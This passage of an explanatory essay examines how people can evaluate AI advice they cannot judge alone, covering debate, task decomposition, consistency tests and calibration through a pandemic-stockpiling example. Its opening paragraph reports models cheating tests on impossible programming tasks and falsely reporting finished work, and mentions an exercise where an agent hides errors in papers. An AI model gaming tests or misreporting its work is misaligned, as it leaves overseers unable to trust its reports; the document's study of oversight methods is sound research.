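Bowkis and colleagues mention some evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of attempts. But evaluators caught these failures, so they don't show that reviewers miss AI mistakes more often than human ones. Testing that would require giving reviewers human and AI work with known mistakes and comparing how many they found in each. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in research papers and another team tries to catch them with AI help.

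### Recognising good advice and producing it

Raters don't have to be as good as the adviser if recognising good advice is easier than producing it, and often it clearly is. A computer can check a proof that mathematicians failed to find for a century and a half. An epidemiologist who never thought about home carers falling ill can see at once that the plan has to allow for it when she reads about the risk in a memo.

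The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose proposals for automating safety research partly inspired the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, argued in 2025 that the difficulty of recognition depends on how people can check the work. Carlsmith's three groups apply to the ministry's questions too:

| How people can check the work | Example in research | Example for the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| **By a metric** | Whether a model predicts text more accurately | Which reminder letter gets more people vaccinated |
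| **By normal science** | Whether a theory in biology fits new experiments | How much an antiviral shortens an illness |
| **By argument alone** | Most philosophy and speculation about the distant future | Whether to plan mainly for influenza |

Metrics make good ideas easy to recognize, which helps explain why AI methods have already beaten researchers' ideas on measured tasks. In normal science, people have to interpret the results, but they can make predictions and run further experiments, and they have a good record of eventually agreeing. When people can only argue, their record is much worse, and disagreements can last for centuries.

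In a good reply to Carlsmith's essay, one critic objected that normal science also depends on insights that no experiment supplies, and gave the example of two measurements of how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a chemical signal. The measurements gave very different answers, and repeating them would only have confirmed both. Somebody had to realise that one of them rested on a false assumption and wasn't measuring reabsorption. Carlsmith answered that the groups describe how people can check an idea, not how hard it is to come up with. Relativity took an extraordinary conceptual leap, but astronomers could test its predictions once Einstein had proposed it.

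The critic then pointed out that checking works for what an AI system suggests, but not for what it leaves out. If a model names a key idea that a paper is missing, a researcher can usually confirm this, but the researcher can't confirm a model's claim that nothing is missing. This is probably the most serious limit on the claim that recognition is easier. The ministry's panel can recognise a good point about carers, but it can't notice that a better plan is missing if neither it nor the adviser has thought of that plan.

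Another critic suggested that people can often reward results without understanding the advice at all. An investor could give an AI system $100,000, promise it a reward if the money grows to $1 billion, and then wait a year before giving the reward, to check that nothing illegal happened. The investor wouldn't need to judge the business decisions. This works if the investor can tolerate losing the money and waiting, and if serious harm would be discovered. A ministry couldn't use this method to compare advice on pandemics, because it can't go through several of them to find out which adviser to reward.

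Strategic advice usually mixes all three of Carlsmith's groups, but the final choice often rests on argument alone because no check is available when somebody has to decide. A pandemic would eventually test the stockpile, but the ministry has to place its order first. By contrast, a company choosing between two prices for a product can try both and count the sales before deciding.

### Splitting advice into checkable claims

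Breaking a recommendation into smaller claims, and giving each to somebody who can check it, can help raters evaluate advice they couldn't judge alone. For the stockpiling memo, an accountant could check the cost of replacing expired drugs, a pharmacologist the claim about how well the drugs work, and a hospital manager the number of beds. The panel would then combine their findings, so nobody would have to judge the whole memo at once.

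The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Model judges agreed with people far more often on Huang and colleagues' narrow rubric questions than on the whole proposals in *TASTE*, though the two studies used different tasks and standards.

Splitting a hard question helps only if the parts are easier than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some parts will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is to the real situation. They consider it an open question how often such parts will be easier than the whole. A large team of people with no training in physics probably couldn't assess a new paper in string theory, however finely they divided it.

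Small mistakes also add up. If a conclusion depends on 20 claims all being true, and raters judge each claim correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, they will judge all 20 correctly only 36% of the time. Combining probabilities is harder. Suppose a drug shortage and a hospital crisis each have a 30% chance of happening. The chance of both is 9% if they are independent, but as much as 30% if the same severe pandemic would cause both. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods for splitting up hard questions have no satisfactory way to handle such connections. Checking every claim in the memo also doesn't cover claims that the adviser left out.

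### Debate between models

In debate, a second model looks for what the first one got wrong or left out. One model argues for the mixed plan and another for the large stockpile, in front of a judge with less expertise than either. Each has an incentive to attack the weakest part of the other's case. The judge may then need to settle only the point that decides the dispute, such as whether enough carers would stay healthy, rather than check a whole two-page memo.

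Experiments suggest that this can work when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. Human judges who could not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The answer was in the text, and the debaters could quote from it. Software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so the judges had some firm facts to rely on.

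A debate about stockpiling has fewer such facts. It can expose a false citation or an arithmetic mistake, but if the answer depends on how many families would cope with a sick relative at home, the judge still has to guess, and experts might dispute that guess. Bowkis and colleagues also point out that debate was designed for arguments in which each step follows logically from the last, whereas a recommendation usually depends on many uncertain pieces of evidence taken together.

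Two debaters can also overlook the same possibility. If both models learned from literature that assumes the next pandemic will be influenza, neither may bring up a coronavirus. Using models from different companies would probably help only a little, given the correlated errors Kim and colleagues found. The ministry could have a human expert join the debate, or assign one model to attack the assumptions both sides accept.

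### Consistency tests

A consistency test asks an adviser several related questions and checks whether the answers could all be true together, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which answers are right. Fluri and colleagues proposed such tests for AI systems whose decisions people are not good enough to judge. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, because a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage. An evaluator who knows nothing about the players can see this, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

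Fluri and colleagues tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. If a board has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting it doesn't change who is winning. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluations of the equivalent boards, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The evaluations differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, or about 180 positions. A beginner could tell from the mismatch that Leela was badly wrong about at least one version of each. A deliberate search for failures found up to nine times as many of the most serious ones as random sampling did.

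The same method works when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo make bail decisions for 1,560 suspects, then asked again with each suspect's criminal record made better or worse. In 78 cases, the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. We can see that these decisions are flawed without knowing whether the suspects would have reoffended.

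ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, applies the idea to subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, where people often have only argument to go on. Cooper and colleagues had models write nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, but only the 567 they checked by hand count towards the index. Some constraints concern probabilities and others preferences. If an adviser prefers the large stockpile to the mixed plan, the mixed plan to vaccine research, and vaccine research to the large stockpile, it can't have a sensible ranking of all three. Cooper and colleagues think that when a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, that is a good sign that people shouldn't, by default, trust its reasoning on them.

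Passing a coherence test is much weaker evidence than failing one. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of surviving the group stage is consistent, but so is a model that gives 1% and 2%, and they can't both be close to the truth. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) bases tests of this kind on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when some assignment of probabilities to all the possible outcomes would produce it. A violation therefore proves that no assignment fits the adviser's answers, while coherence shows only that at least one does. There are usually infinitely many, and choosing among them takes evidence about the actual world. Britain's plans before 2020 could have passed every test of this kind even though they prepared the country for the wrong virus.

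An adviser can even be consistent because it knows nothing. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their tests, including the one that requires the probabilities of an event happening and not happening to add up to 100%.

### How closely consistency follows accuracy

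Still, consistency could be useful evidence if accurate advisers tend to be more consistent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that models with more coherent stock market forecasts were also more accurate. Models were less coherent on questions with richer logical connections, even if they did well on simpler ones, so evaluators probably learn more from demanding tests.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found a similar pattern within each of seven recent models. In one kind of question, a model read reports from a news source along with the source's past record, and gave the probability that a claim was true. In separate conversations, it also gave the probabilities needed to calculate the answer another way:

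P(true) = P(careful) × P(true if careful) + P(careless) × P(true if careless)

where "careful" and "careless" describe the source. The larger the gap between a model's direct answer and this calculation, the further its direct answer tended to be from the true probability (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this relation is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The most consistent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average gap of only 0.08 on Potash's scale, but its average error was 0.34, about four times as large. It often gave two answers that agreed with each other and were both somewhat wrong.

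The relation seems weaker for arguments. In *a preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld tested whether models gave an argument the same mark after a slight rewording, and compared this with how closely their marks matched the human ratings in LMCA. Inconsistency correlated with error at 0.38 across 32 models, after Oesterheld excluded one outlier, and at 0.24 across 116 sets of instructions for a single model. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Error here is also measured against human opinion, so the result doesn't show whether consistent models are better at judging arguments that the raters misjudged.

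Making an adviser consistent doesn't necessarily make it accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of revising forecasts from GPT-5.1. Asking a model without special training to reconcile related forecasts removed all the measured inconsistencies but made the Brier score about 4% worse. To see how this can happen, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a vaccine shortage will happen and a 60% chance that it won't. Changing both to 50% makes them consistent. If the shortage happens, the squared error on the first forecast rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the error on the second falls from 0.36 to 0.25. The total error falls, but somebody who cares only about the first question has a worse forecast.

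Yuan and colleagues got better results by training a model to read the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts. It reduced the inconsistencies by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by about 9%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by less than 3%. The ministry could likewise use inconsistencies to find the parts of a memo that need another look. If the adviser's estimate of lives saved overall is higher than any of its estimates for mild, moderate and severe pandemics, someone should check the assumptions behind each estimate.

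### Calibrating ratings on known results

Some advice produces results within a few months, and evaluators can use those results to measure how well the raters' opinions predict success. Suppose the ministry's panel rates 400 plans of various kinds, and the ministry learns how 60 of them turned out. Of the 40 that the panel had approved, 26 worked (65%), and of the 20 that it had rejected, eight worked (40%). The ministry can then treat the panel's approval of any of the other 340 plans as modest evidence in that plan's favour, but not as proof. The estimate is rough, because the gap of 25 percentage points has a standard error of about 13.

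Paleka and colleagues examined which consistency tests are worth using by comparing language models' consistency with their accuracy on questions that resolved in mid-2024. Tests of conditional probabilities were the most informative. One of these checks whether the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second given the first, equals the chance of both. Inconsistency on this test had a correlation with the Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. For the simpler test that an event's chances of happening and not happening add up to 100%, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the less consistent models were, if anything, more accurate. An evaluator who had picked the simpler test because it seemed obvious could have ranked the models badly.

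They then wrote 3,000 consistency tests from questions that resolve by or in 2028, so nobody could yet score the forecasts by results. The known results can't show whether what held for forecasts a few months ahead also holds several years ahead, so relying on these tests means assuming it does. Paleka and colleagues also warn that they tested only a few models, and that better models may simply be more consistent and more accurate.

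The ministry faces a bigger gap of the same kind. Plans with quick results are mostly small, familiar and reversible, so the panel's record on reminder letters may be a poor guide to its judgment of stockpiles. Even a modest difference in the panel's accuracy changes the adviser's estimated accuracy a lot. In the earlier two-option example, 66% agreement with a panel that is right 70% of the time implied that the adviser was right 90% of the time. If that 70% came from questions with known answers and the panel is right on 80% of the unresolved ones, the adviser's accuracy is only 77%. If the panel is right on only 60% of them, the formula gives an impossible 130%, so the adviser's and panel's errors can't be independent.

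Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods such as debate on questions that experts can judge and other people can't. The ministry could give family doctors memos whose quality epidemiologists can assess reliably, and see whether debates between models bring the doctors' ratings closer to the epidemiologists'. If they do, debates might also help epidemiologists judge advice they can't assess reliably on their own. But a method can pass this test by steering people towards answers that look right to experts, because those answers are usually right for these memos. The epidemiologists would need the most help with memos like the one against antivirals, where the right answer may look wrong to them too.
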